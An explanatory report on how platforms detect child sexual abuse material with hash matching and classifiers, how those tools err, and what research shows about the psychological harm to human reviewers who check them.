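# Checking harmful-content classifiers while limiting what human reviewers must see

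## What automated detection does and where people check it

Social networks, cloud storage services and messaging apps receive far more images than people could look through, so many of them automatically scan uploads for material that the law or their own rules forbid. The most serious category is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is images or videos showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Similar tools look for graphic violence, terrorist propaganda and intimate pictures shared without consent. All of these tools make mistakes, so people check their results to settle individual cases and to learn how often the tools are wrong. Checking usually means opening the image, which can harm the reviewer. The practical problem is to check the tools reliably while opening as few images as possible.

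In this report, "reviewer" means anyone whose job includes opening flagged material to judge it, whatever their title and whether they work for a platform, a hotline, a police force or an auditing body.

### The route of one image

Take a photograph that someone uploads to a cloud storage account. The service first computes a hash, a short code derived from the file, and compares it with a hash list, a shared database of hashes of images that people have already judged abusive. NCMEC's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms* separates cryptographic hashes, which match only identical files, from perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or slightly alters a picture, so that near-copies match as well. (NCMEC is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the nonprofit that runs the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation.)

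Nobody has to open the photograph at this stage, which the Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* (2026), an industry account, describes as a gain for privacy. But NCMEC's analysts have already viewed an earlier copy, since they look at an image at least three times before its hash goes on the list that companies receive. People still have to view an image when it first turns up, but hash matching spares them from viewing later copies.

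Platforms differ in what they do with a match. Yahoo's own reviewers evaluate the images that matching detects. Other platforms send a report without human review, either because they have too few reviewers or because they do not want to expose staff to the images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, which drew on interviews with 66 people in industry, policing and civil society.

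If the photograph matches no known hash, a classifier may score it. A classifier is a trained model that estimates how likely an image, even a new one, is to be abusive. Its results are less certain than hash matches. Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* explains that a specialist team looks at each newly flagged image before Google reports it, and that known material makes up roughly 90% of the imagery it reports. The rest requires more human judgement and can include abuse that no authority yet knows about.

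Flagged images then wait in a review queue. Most companies don't make theirs public, but Coop, an open-source review tool, has public documentation. According to its guide, ROOST's *Child Safety (NCMEC)*, an image can enter the child-safety queue through a hash match, a classifier score, a user's complaint or a moderator's decision to escalate it. Coop then identifies the uploader and gathers every image and video ever associated with that account into one job. The reviewer chooses an incident type, grades each item that will be reported according to the child's apparent age and the kind of act, adds labels such as "infant" or "generativeAi", and submits the report. The combined report is much more useful than a stream of single files, but one flag can put a whole account's images and videos in front of a reviewer, who can't know beforehand what is among them.

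The largest platforms have often used contractors as reviewers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has relied on thousands of them for moderation of all kinds, but announced in March 2026 that it would reduce their role over the next few years in favour of AI. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying that people will still handle the highest-risk decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites an undated Financial Times figure that language models replace half of all human review requests at Meta. Child-safety queues may be closed to contractors anyway. ROOST's *NCMEC Reporting* states that Coop's access rules exclude external moderators.

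Once the service decides that an image is CSAM, it removes and reports the image. It may also act against the uploader. Google lists an educational warning, a restriction on some products and the loss of the whole account as possible measures. Its staff may first examine the surrounding content, which means they open more material.

In the United States, the report goes to NCMEC's CyberTipline. A hotline analyst there may open the file, estimate the child's age range and label what the image contains, so that police can see which cases are urgent. NCMEC's systems then recognise further copies automatically. Whether the analyst may open the file can depend on whether someone at the platform did so first, so the reporting form has a box for "File Viewed by Company". NCMEC passes reports to police forces around the world, where an investigating officer may also view the file. If police seize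 a phone or laptop, they have a new set of files to sort, and they now use classifiers for this too. Google expects its tools to cut forensic analysis time by 80% to 90% in a Costa Rica pilot while limiting what investigators see (Brooks, 2026, *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*).

Meanwhile, Google allows the uploader to appeal twice in such cases. An uploader who appeals agrees to a review of the account's data, and a Google reviewer re-evaluates the case on the second attempt. If the appeal succeeds, Google restores the account.

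### How much material there is

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* puts the year's total at 21.3 million reports. About 170,000 came from members of the public, and nearly all the rest came from online services. Just over 300 companies submitted reports, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the total.

A single report can hold many files, so the file count is a better guide than the report count to how much material reviewers face. Companies attached 61.8 million files: 29.4 million images, 26.3 million videos and 6.1 million others. Only 13.9 million of the images and 7.3 million of the videos were unique, and hash matching can keep the duplicates away from staff. NCMEC labelled more than 14.6 million files during the year.

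By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. If each hash represents one file and each file was viewed three times, the list required more than 36 million viewings. These totals measure what services reported, not the amount of abuse online. They leave out whatever the tools missed and include a good deal of material that was never abusive.

### Two kinds of error

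A small example is enough to define the measures. Ten images arrive, four abusive and six harmless, and a classifier gives each a score between 0 and 1. The abusive images score 0.96, 0.91, 0.82 and 0.25. The harmless ones score 0.87, 0.58, 0.31, 0.22, 0.12 and 0.05. The service must choose a threshold, the score at which it flags an image. (Perceptual hashing needs one as well, set as a degree of similarity.)

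With the threshold at 0.5, five images go to the queue. Two of them are harmless, and each of those is a false positive. The abusive image that scored 0.25 goes through unflagged, which makes it a false negative. Precision is the share of flagged items that are really abusive, here three out of five, or 60%. Recall is the share of all abusive items that the tool flagged, here three out of four, or 75%. Moving the threshold trades one against the other:

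| Threshold | Images flagged | Abusive among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 7 | 4 | 57% | 100% |

A viewing, the unit for counting exposure, is one person opening one item once. At the middle threshold, a reviewer who opens all five items in the queue makes five viewings, three of them of abuse. If a second reviewer checks the same five items, the total rises to ten viewings, six of them of abuse, but the reviewers still find only three abusive images.

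After opening those five images, the reviewer can calculate the tool's precision but not its recall, because the missed image is among the five that nobody opened. On a real service, where abusive images are a very small share of uploads, looking for misses by hand would mean opening a great many strangers' private photographs.

### Who pays for a mistake

A false negative does the most harm to the child in the picture. If the image is new, the abuse may still be going on, and a flag might have helped stop it. If the image is old, it keeps circulating. NCMEC describes one child whose images have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions. Sexton (2026), chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, argues in *Separating fact from fiction* that each re-upload continues the victimisation. A match to an old image can also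 lead to a child who is in danger now. Google describes a case in which a report of one known item led police to someone who was abusing children in their care, and to the rescue of three of those children.

A false positive harms the user first. The typical worry is that a system will flag a parent's picture of a child in the bath or the back garden, though Google says it designed its systems to recognise such pictures as benign. When one is flagged, a stranger looks at a family photograph. If that reviewer also misjudges it, or if the platform reports it without review, the user may lose their account and be reported to the authorities, and the report can include identifying information. Sexton, who argues strongly for detection, wants robust means of redress for this reason.

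False positives also harm other children by taking up time that analysts and police could spend on their cases. The Stanford researchers found that officers were overwhelmed and often could not tell which of two similar reports would uncover ongoing abuse.

Most of the harm to reviewers comes from correct flags. A false positive usually shows them something innocuous, but there are exceptions. In 2025 some of Meta's reports to NCMEC contained gore that had nothing to do with child exploitation. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) traced this to a fault in how its systems bundled media files together. Such an error can expose people at another organisation to violent images they had no reason to expect.

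### Two reasons to open an image

In decision review, a person opens an item to decide what happens to it. Examples include Google's check of each new item its classifier finds, appeals, and NCMEC's three reviews of an image before it shares the hash. NCMEC's decision also affects every later copy of the image on every service that uses the hash list. In quality review, a person opens a sample of items to measure how well the system performs, and the review need not change what happens to any of them. Google mentions internal quality control over its CSAM processing and independent verification of its hash database. An outside auditor who opened images would also be doing quality review.

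The number of viewings in decision review rises with the number of flags, while in quality review somebody controls it by choosing the sample size, and may choose one that is too large or too small.

Where reviewers open everything the tool flags, their verdicts already give its precision, and a separate sample to measure it would expose them to harmful content unnecessarily. Where they do not, precision can fall very low before anyone notices. Amazon's AI division sent NCMEC about 1.1 million reports in 2025, about a twentieth of all the reports NCMEC received that year. Most or all of them were about suspected CSAM in datasets for training AI models. After human review, the company judged 99.6% of the reports to be false positives and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, a precision of 0.4%, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* (2026).

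### Why better tools do not simply solve the problem

People can find some errors without opening the reported files. For example, Meta's systems sent NCMEC a wave of duplicate reports in mid-2025, and comparing files or account details can catch duplicates. But someone often has to look at a picture to tell whether it shows an ordinary bath or a crime.

It would be natural to hope that better classifiers will make this easier on reviewers. An illustration in Google's *Fighting child sexual abuse online* gives reason for doubt. A reviewer faces 100,000 suspected images, of which 7,500 are CSAM. At ten seconds an image, a week allows 14,400 viewings. Taking the images as they come, the reviewer finds 1,070 abusive ones. If a classifier puts the likeliest first, the same week yields over 7,000. (Google calls this a 700% improvement; the figures work out at about six and a half times as many.)

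This is plainly good for the children in those images. Google adds that less noisy queues reduce the toll on reviewers, which is true in the sense that reviewers waste far less time on harmless pictures. But they still view the same number of images in the week, and the abusive share rises from about 7% to nearly half. Without the classifier, a reviewer would take about seven weeks to work through the whole pile, and the 7,500 abusive images would be spread across all seven. High precision concentrates that exposure, so the reviewer sees nearly all of them in the first week. At Amazon's much lower precision, a reviewer would open around 250 files for each abusive one, and the people who uploaded the harmless files would fall under suspicion.

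## What viewing abusive material does to reviewers

A good classifier concentrates a reviewer's exposure to abusive material, and how much that matters depends on what causes the harm. If every viewing adds to the harm, the way to protect reviewers is to show them less material. If the harm comes mostly from quotas, bad management and having nobody to talk to, improving the workplace will help more than shortening the queue. Researchers have published evidence for both views, but much of it is weaker than it first appears.

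### How an image can injure someone who was not there

Most of this research concerns post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or something close to it. PTSD has four groups of symptoms: intrusions, avoidance of reminders, lasting negative changes in mood and outlook, and over-alertness that disturbs sleep. An intrusion is an unwanted, involuntary memory of something the person has seen. Something nearby may trigger it, or it may occur without an obvious trigger.

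A diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) requires a qualifying event. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, lists these events under Criterion A, and since 2013 the list has included "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of traumatic events. The manual's examples are emergency workers who collect human remains and police officers who are repeatedly exposed to details of child abuse. Exposure through pictures or electronic media counts only if it is part of someone's work. A moderator who reviews abuse videos for a living can therefore meet the criterion, but must also have the symptoms to be diagnosed.

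*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) explains the injury as a form of fear learning. After a direct trauma, the brain links the fear to whatever was present at the time, and those cues later set off memories, bodily alarm and avoidance. People also learn fear by watching what happens to others. For example, someone who sees a serious crash on television may start to avoid the junction where it happened. Learning fear this way is generally less likely to cause lasting illness than being in physical danger, and most people don't develop PTSD even after direct trauma.

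Interviews convey what the symptoms are like better than scores do. Spence and Bifulco (2023), in *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, interviewed 11 people from eight countries who reviewed CSAM for companies or hotlines. Images came back to them during sex with their partners, and some had to stop having sex. Being near children also brought images back, and a few interviewees avoided children, especially those who might become upset. One slept two or three hours a night for a week. Others had become suspicious of men in general, or felt that the world had lost some of its colour.

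Many reviewers coped by shutting down emotionally during the first few months and treating the material as something to analyse, but not everyone could. One reviewer felt a duty not to leave a child alone with the trauma, even years after the event. Reviewers who lost their distance in this way looked at more than the job required, so the number of items in a queue does not always limit how much a reviewer sees.

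The sample was eleven volunteers found through advertisements and word of mouth, which is not enough to establish how common these effects are, and the interviewers used no diagnostic test. But some interviewees first said the work had not affected them, then described past or present difficulties when the interviewer asked further. Questionnaires may miss such people because they don't allow follow-up questions.

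### How common it is

Gauthier and colleagues made the most careful attempt to quantify these effects, in two studies. The larger study recruited 166 moderators through international contractors linked to a major technology company, targeting workers in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. These moderators spent an average of three hours a day sorting potentially distressing material, and two thirds handled material involving physical or sexual abuse of children. They reported an average of 13 work-related intrusions in the previous two weeks.

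On a standard PTSD questionnaire, 43 of the 166 moderators (25.9%) scored above the level that suggests a probable diagnosis. The paper also reports 47.8%, which is the same 43 people as a share of the 90 who reported a qualifying traumatic event, but the lower figure is the right one for moderators as a group. On a depression questionnaire, 48.5% reached the level for probable major depression, and 68.7% reported moderate or severe physical complaints such as headaches and stomach trouble. These rates are far above those in the general population, where 0.2% to 8.4% of people have PTSD in a given year, depending on the country. However, the population figures measure how many people have the disorder, not how many score high on a questionnaire. The PTSD questionnaire also covers trauma from any part of life, so some of the 43 may have scored high because of an assault or an accident.

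The second study was much smaller but more detailed. It compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people of similar age, income and education who labelled ordinary data or did technical support. Trained interviewers, supervised by clinical psychologists, assessed everyone twice, three months apart.

Five of the 19 moderators (26.3%) scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, almost exactly the international rate. But when interviewers applied the full diagnostic criteria, only one had current PTSD, and two had met the criteria at some point in their lives. The figure of about 26% is therefore the share of moderators with worrying scores, and the true rate of PTSD could be a good deal lower.

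In this study, the moderators' average PTSD severity at interview was one and a half standard deviations above the comparison group's (d = 1.50), which is normally a very large gap. But both averages were low. On a scale that runs to 80, the moderators averaged 5.6 and the comparison group 0.04. Interviewers rated symptoms only for people with a qualifying exposure, and just one of the 26 comparison workers had one. If that person scored a single point and the other 25 counted as zero, the average would be 0.04. So the moderators did have some symptoms from their work that people in quieter jobs lacked, but the large gap doesn't mean those symptoms were severe. On the questionnaire, where everyone answered the same items, 26.3% of moderators and 15.4% of the comparison group scored above the cut-off, which is not a reliable difference.

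The findings on depression are also mixed. On questionnaires, 42.1% of the moderators and 30.8% of the comparison workers scored in the range for probable depression, a difference that is again too small to be conclusive in groups of this size. Interviewers found a current mood disorder in three moderators and no comparison workers, which the paper reports as about eight times the risk. Interviewers also found a history of major depression in 11 of the 19 moderators and 7 of the 26 comparison workers, though some of the moderators' depression may have begun before the job. Three months later, the moderators still had more PTSD symptoms at interview and reported more intrusions, but the groups no longer differed in depression.

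### Exposure or working conditions?

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on more than the "dose" of exposure. Hours per day with distressing material did not predict PTSD or depression scores in either sample. Negative automatic thoughts, such as about being a failure, were the strongest predictor, with standardised coefficients between 0.39 and 0.74, where 0 means no association. Avoidant coping, such as denial or drinking, and stress outside work were also associated with worse scores in most of the analyses. In the international sample, people who told fewer others about their job had more symptoms. A poor workplace culture was associated with more depression but not more PTSD.

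This doesn't prove that exposure hardly matters. Most participants spent about four hours a day or less on distressing material, perhaps because employers capped it, and a study can't detect the effect of something that barely varies. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Some of the strong predictors are also close to being symptoms. Distress over intrusions predicted PTSD scores, but intrusions are part of PTSD, and depressed people naturally have more negative thoughts.

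Negative thoughts and avoidant coping predicted symptom scores three months later, but the analysis did not adjust for how ill people were at the start, so it does little to show which came first. For PTSD, it also included only about two dozen people. None of the workplace measures predicted later symptoms, even though the paper's discussion lists workplace culture among the predictors that held over time. At least in these data, the evidence for blaming the workplace is therefore no stronger than the evidence for blaming exposure.

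Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, come down on the other side. They surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company in the entertainment industry. Just over a third of them had come across CSAM at work. The survey included a ten-question measure of general distress and a scale for secondary trauma, which means trauma-like symptoms caused by other people's suffering. With age, sex, region and time in the job taken into account, average scores differed by how often people saw content that distressed them:

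| How often | Distress | Secondary trauma |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 16.9 | 51.5 |
| Weekly or monthly | 12.7 | 42.8 |
| Less often | 12.3 | 42.6 |

This looks more like a single step at daily exposure than the dose–response effect Spence and DeMarco call it. People who saw distressing material every day were clearly worse off, while those who saw it weekly or monthly were hardly different from those who almost never did. An anonymous online survey that Spence and other colleagues published in 2024 also found more distress and secondary trauma with daily exposure than with exposure less than once a month. Nobody knew who had received that survey or how many had ignored it, and people harmed by the job may have been more likely to answer. This is much less of a concern for Spence and DeMarco's later survey, which had a response rate of 80%.

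The survey asked participants how often they saw content that *they* found distressing. A moderator who is already struggling will find more of the queue distressing, so part of the association may arise because distress increases reported exposure. Avoidant coping was associated with worse scores, much as in the other study. Tackling problems directly was associated with better scores, a link that Gauthier and colleagues did not find in their international sample. Half of the 89 people who had moved to moderation from customer support said that their wellbeing had improved, which suggests that the images are not the only thing that affects moderators' wellbeing.

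The two papers' results could easily both be true, even though their conclusions appear to conflict. One paper compares people who nearly all review distressing material for a few hours a day, and finds that an extra hour makes no visible difference. The other includes many people who rarely see such material, and finds a difference between them and people who see it every day.

In *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing exposure and employment together. They surveyed 134 current and former moderators, mostly for Meta and TikTok, from 12 African countries, and interviewed 15 of them. In a single regression, with employment held constant, each step up a seven-step scale of exposure, from rarely to several times a day, was associated with 0.9 more points of distress, or a little over five points across the whole scale. With exposure held constant,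 former moderators who had found another job scored about four points lower on distress than those who had not, which is roughly similar to the difference across the exposure scale.

That regression did not include pay, permits or management. The evidence on them comes from the interviews, in which moderators described job advertisements that mentioned translation or customer service, work permits that expired while they were living abroad, secrecy agreements that kept them from talking to their families, and counsellors who passed confidences on to managers. These are serious harms in themselves and could well make the effects of the images worse, though the paper doesn't measure by how much.

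It also finds an average distress score of 21.9, about twice the 10.7 that Spence and DeMarco reported. Abdelkadir and colleagues point to labour conditions to explain the gap, but the African moderators also saw distressing content more often. 66% of them saw it several times a day, while only 29% of Spence and DeMarco's participants saw it at least daily. Differences in recruitment probably widened the gap too. Abdelkadir's team recruited through moderators' own online groups, where people with grievances are easy to reach, and had help from union members. Spence and DeMarco relied on the employer to pass on the survey link, and the company approved their manuscript.

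The effects of the material are hard to separate from the effects of working conditions because the same employer usually controls both. A quota, for example, is a working condition that also sets how many images a person opens. The CSAM reviewers whom Spence and Bifulco interviewed complained about quotas and about managers who gave no thought to what reviewers were watching, and they described this as pressure on top of the content. I don't expect another one-off survey to separate the two effects, because that would require an employer to change either the exposure or the working conditions while keeping the other the same.

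### The diagnoses in Kenya

The best-known figures come from a lawsuit that 185 former Facebook moderators in Nairobi brought against Meta and Samasource, the outsourcing company they had worked for. In December 2024 their lawyers filed medical reports with Kenya's employment court. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had diagnosed PTSD and other conditions among the moderators. Stockwell (2024) reports in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* that 144 of the moderators volunteered for assessment and that Kanyanya classed 81% of those 144 as having severe PTSD.

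A psychiatrist examined these people, which is better evidence than a questionnaire score. Even if none of the 41 claimants who weren't examined had PTSD, about 63% of all the claimants would still have a severe case. But people who join a lawsuit over psychological injury are more likely to be injured than colleagues who don't, and each of these claimants was asking for 50 million Kenyan shillings for mental distress. Although this is no reason to think they invented their symptoms, it means the 81% figure can't be reliably applied to Facebook moderators in general, let alone to everyone who reviews images.

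Their circumstances also combined many possible causes of harm. The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* describes an affidavit in which Kanyanya reports that moderators reviewed graphic material for eight hours a day, and sometimes ten, about twice as long as the Seattle moderators. The claimants also allege unfair pay, crowded shared housing and recruitment amounting to trafficking for forced labour. When they were examined, they had been out of the work for about a year, after dismissals they consider unlawful. Their illness had evidently lasted, but the court case and the loss of their jobs could have helped to prolong it.

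The diagnoses are good evidence that some people who do this work under bad conditions suffer very serious injuries. They can't show which part of the job caused the injuries.

### What the measurements miss

In *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, Gonzalez and Matias (2024) looked for better instruments by examining 143 studies that tested psychological scales in related occupations, such as social work. They identified 12 scales that researchers could adapt to content review. Several are screening tools, which identify people who should see a professional but cannot confirm or rule out illness. The Seattle interviews show how widely screening scores and actual illness can differ.

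The scales were also developed for other jobs. One of the main measures of secondary trauma, the Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale, was written for clinicians who treat traumatised clients, and it assumes that workers can choose their cases, which many moderators can't. Gonzalez and Matias found tests of it in only three languages and five countries. The leading burnout scale has been tested in 23 languages, but burnout describes someone's relation to work and isn't a diagnosis. Some workers may also hide symptoms on any questionnaire because they fear losing their jobs.

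Even on a well-known scale, comparisons can mislead when the general-population average is uncertain. Spence and DeMarco compare their moderators' average distress score of 10.7 with a general-population average of 4.7. Abdelkadir and colleagues use the same scale but give the general-population average as 9.9, which would put Spence and DeMarco's moderators only slightly above it. The African sample's 21.9 is high by either standard.

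The field most lacks measurements of reviewers' mental health from before they start the job. Without them, researchers can't tell whether moderation made people ill or whether people who were already unwell were more likely to take the job. It is just as possible that studies understate the harm, because the reviewers who suffer most may leave before researchers survey them. Among TikTok moderators in the African survey, those who had left averaged 21.1 on the distress scale, while those still working averaged 17.2. This difference could mean that the job does lasting damage or that the most distressed moderators were the ones who quit.

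Long-term studies are rare. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that gave them a resilience training programme. On a scale from 10 to 50, the average score for secondary traumatic stress was 21.1 in the first three months of employment and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months. Burnout rose slightly. This is limited but reassuring evidence that not everyone who does the work steadily gets worse.

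This evidence is limited. The researchers work for TaskUs, the company screens applicants for psychological suitability, and there was no group without the training. The first measurement came about two months into the job on average. Only 131 of the 311 participants had a final score, and they started with slightly less secondary traumatic stress, averaging 20.2 compared with 21.8 for everyone else, a figure implied by the published averages. Some of the other 180 had joined too late for a third survey, but others may have left. The questions are also about how "helping" people has affected the respondent, which doesn't quite suit someone who sorts files and never meets the people in them.

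### What to count when planning a check

Viewings are the first thing to count, mainly because the designer of a check controls them directly by choosing how many images people open and how many people open each one. None of these studies counted viewings. The closest measure is how often people see distressing material. Daily exposure was associated with more distress in both surveys that Spence worked on, and the African survey found that distress rose with frequency. I think this moderately supports keeping viewings down, but it doesn't support any particular safe number. Viewings should be counted per person and per day as well as in total, since one company's data suggest that the important difference may be between seeing such material every day and seeing it less often. Viewings of harmless images should be counted separately.

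Hours are easy to record but are a poor measure of how much material a reviewer sees. Gonzalez and Matias cite reports of moderators on one platform who had 15 seconds for each video, and of dating-app moderators who had 100 seconds for each profile. In three hours, a reviewer would see 720 items at the faster pace and 108 at the slower one. The one study that tested hours found no association with symptoms, but it covered only a narrow range of hours. Its result is weak evidence that adding an hour to a short shift is harmless, and it can't be extended to an eight-hour day like the one in Nairobi.

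The severity of the material almost certainly affects how much it harms reviewers, though the evidence is thin. The surveys don't separate people who see hate speech, pornography, terrorism and child abuse, so we can't use them to compare the effects of each. In the interviews with CSAM reviewers, one moderator thought colleagues left sooner when they worked on child abuse or terrorism than on bullying or election misinformation. People also differed in what they could bear. One could not work on sexual material involving animals because they had a dog at home, and some found text worse than pictures. A designer can record the category and grade that reviewers already assign to each item, but a low grade doesn't mean the item is easy for everyone.

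Control over the work is the hardest of these to quantify. It includes whether a reviewer can skip an item, stop for the day, set the pace or refuse a category. Gauthier and colleagues cite research in other occupations showing that high demands combined with little control are among the strongest predictors of depressive symptoms. Their own questionnaire asked about workplace culture, not control, and found only a modest link between culture and depression. The case for giving reviewers control therefore rests on research in other occupations and on moderators' accounts of their own work. Recording the quota for each check and whether reviewers could skip items takes little effort, and without those records nobody will be able to test whether control matters.

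## How hash matching and classifiers make mistakes

The number of images reviewers have to open depends largely on how often the detection tool is wrong. Hash matching and classifiers fail for different reasons. Amazon's mistaken reports in 2025, about a million of them, came from a scan for known material, even though hash matching has the better reputation because it looks for copies of images that people have already judged.

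### Exact and perceptual hashes

An exact, or cryptographic, hash depends on every byte of a file, so changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper by the British communications regulator Ofcom, treats the risk of error in exact matching as negligible. But when an app compresses a picture or changes its format, the bytes change and the copy no longer matches.

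A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. In Ofcom's simplified example, a program turns a photograph grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It averages the brightness within each square, then writes 1 or 0 depending on whether the square is brighter or darker than the overall average. The result is the 25-bit string 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. A smaller copy of the photograph has the same pattern of light and dark, so its hash is nearly the same.

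PDQ is a more elaborate version that Facebook, now Meta, uses on its own services and released to the public in Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested it on Australian police data and outlined how it works:

1. The program shrinks the image by averaging small areas.
2. It describes the result as a mixture of wave patterns, some broad and some fine, and records the strength of each pattern in a table of 16 by 16 values.
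3. It finds the median of those 256 values and writes 1 for each value above the median and 0 for each of the others. This gives a hash of 256 bits.
4. To compare two images, it counts the positions at which their hashes differ. The short strings 10110010 and 10010011, for example, differ in two places, so the distance between them is 2.

The PDQ hashes of two unrelated images should differ in about 128 of their 256 bits, as two series of coin tosses would. PDQ's developers regard a distance (the number of differing bits) of 30 or less as a confident match, though the documentation for one version, on pkg.go.dev, gives 31. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, the standard deviation would be 8, so a distance of 30 would be about 12 standard deviations below the average, and accidental matches would practically never happen. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*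 (2022) tested several algorithms on a million Flickr images and found that PDQ's distances do cluster tightly around half the bits. PDQ also scores each image for quality, because a nearly featureless picture, such as one with a large plain background, is more likely to match something by accident.

Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images from ten investigations, all of which police had already classed as child exploitation material. When they converted the images to other file formats, 99.96% of the copies still matched. Heavier changes caused many more misses. When PDQ misses a copy, a person may have to look at it again as if it were new. Dalins and colleagues estimate that such repeat exposures number hundreds of thousands a year in Australian law enforcement. They call this estimate conservative but give no count to support it.

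### How a hash match goes wrong

A match means only that an upload closely resembles an image on the list. If the people who added that image were wrong to judge it abusive, services that use the list repeat their mistake. Ofcom points out that outsiders can rarely check for such mistakes, because the list contains only hashes and it may be illegal to possess the images behind them. NCMEC's list, however, has had an outside audit. A moderator who can't see the listed image can't confirm the match and has to judge the upload on its own.

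The other source of error is the threshold. A looser threshold catches more altered copies, but also more pictures that merely look similar. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) set PDQ to match two images even if 32.5% of their hash bits differed, or about 83 of the 256. The false-positive rate (the share of harmless images flagged) was 1%, so a million harmless images would produce 10,000 false matches. The researchers chose this setting for an experiment, and it is far looser than PDQ's developers recommend.

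For PhotoDNA, the Microsoft algorithm that most services use, the usual figure is much more impressive. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), its second report on voluntary scanning by messaging services, puts the false-positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, trace this number to a 2019 document by Hany Farid, who helped to develop PhotoDNA, and say that it doesn't explain how he arrived at it. They also tested the algorithm themselves, on 202,599 unmodified photographs of celebrities' faces. Microsoft doesn't publish its threshold, so they used two values from earlier research:

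| Threshold | Pairs of different photographs that matched | Share of known copies missed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (stricter) | 1 | 24.1% |
| 175 (looser) | 32 | 17.8% |

One false match may not contradict the official figure as sharply as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel suggest. Their collection contains nearly 20 billion possible pairs of photographs, so if "1 in 50 billion" refers to comparisons between two images, the result at the stricter threshold is fairly close to it. But a service compares each upload with every hash on its list, so the error rate per upload is much higher than the rate per comparison. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that in a collection of 10 million such photographs, 0.05% would falsely match another one at the stricter threshold and 1.6% at the looser. An upload compared with 10 million hashes would have about the same chance of a false match if uploads and listed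 images look as much alike as celebrity portraits do. A million uploads would then produce about 500 false matches at the stricter threshold or 16,000 at the looser.

Real services probably do much better than this. The same researchers found no false matches among photographs without people, and most uploads are not portraits. Microsoft told the Commission that it scanned 9.6 billion items in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, its reviewers would also have had to reject nearly five million false matches.

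Photographs of faces are still a more relevant test than landscapes. Dalins and colleagues noticed that some bits in PDQ hashes were more often 1 than 0, or the reverse, particularly in the police images, probably because pictures of one kind tend to have similar compositions. Tests on random photographs may therefore understate how often lawful pictures of people match listed ones. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold CSAM to help them test this directly, but had received no positive response when they submitted their paper.

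A longer list of hashes finds more abuse, but it also gives each harmless upload more chances to match by accident. Thorn, a nonprofit that supplies detection software, offers its customers 76.6 million hashes, according to its *Technical Innovation* (2025).

### How a classifier scores an image

To build a classifier, developers start with images that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. The model gives each image a score, and the training program adjusts the model's internal values so that abusive images score higher and harmless ones lower. After many rounds, the developers test the model on labelled images they kept out of training. Thorn compares the process to a spam filter that improves as users correct it. Reviewers' decisions, including mistaken ones, can therefore become training data.

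An image that the classifier scores above the service's threshold goes to the review queue or triggers an automatic action. A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of abuse, because developers usually train classifiers on a far higher share of abusive images than real uploads contain. A service has to test the scores on its own traffic to find out how many flags at a given threshold are correct.

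Age is one of the hardest things for a classifier to get right, and a sexual picture may be lawful if the person is 18 but criminal if they are 17. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) tested an age-estimation system on 146,735 images. Its estimates were wrong by an average of 2.3 years for children aged 4 to 7 and 5.8 years for people aged 17 and 18. The system was supposed to pass anyone under 20 to a model specialising in children, but it passed on only 40.7% of the 17- and 18-year-olds. It also passed on 7.6% of people aged 19 to 30.

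A CSAM classifier has the same difficulty judging age as this system, which doesn't look for abuse. When the classifier mistakes teenagers for adults, their images become false negatives. On a service with a lot of lawful pornography, mistaking even a small share of adults for children would fill the review queue with false positives.

Even detecting that a child is present can be difficult. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) combined an image model with a search for child-related words in captions. In a test on 10,000 captioned images, the combination flagged 93.9% of the pictures with children, but also 35% of those without. Only 35.2% of its flags were correct. The filter was meant to keep pictures of children out of AI training data, where missing a child matters more than discarding a harmless picture. A tool with a different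 purpose could be set to flag fewer pictures.

Context causes errors that better age estimates would not fix. A family's bath photograph and an abusive image may both show a naked child but differ in the pose, the framing or the photographer's purpose. The legal category is also broader than many people expect. Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, notes that US federal law treats sexual pictures that teenagers willingly take of themselves as CSAM. A classifier trained on one definition will make errors under another, even if it recognises everything in the picture correctly.

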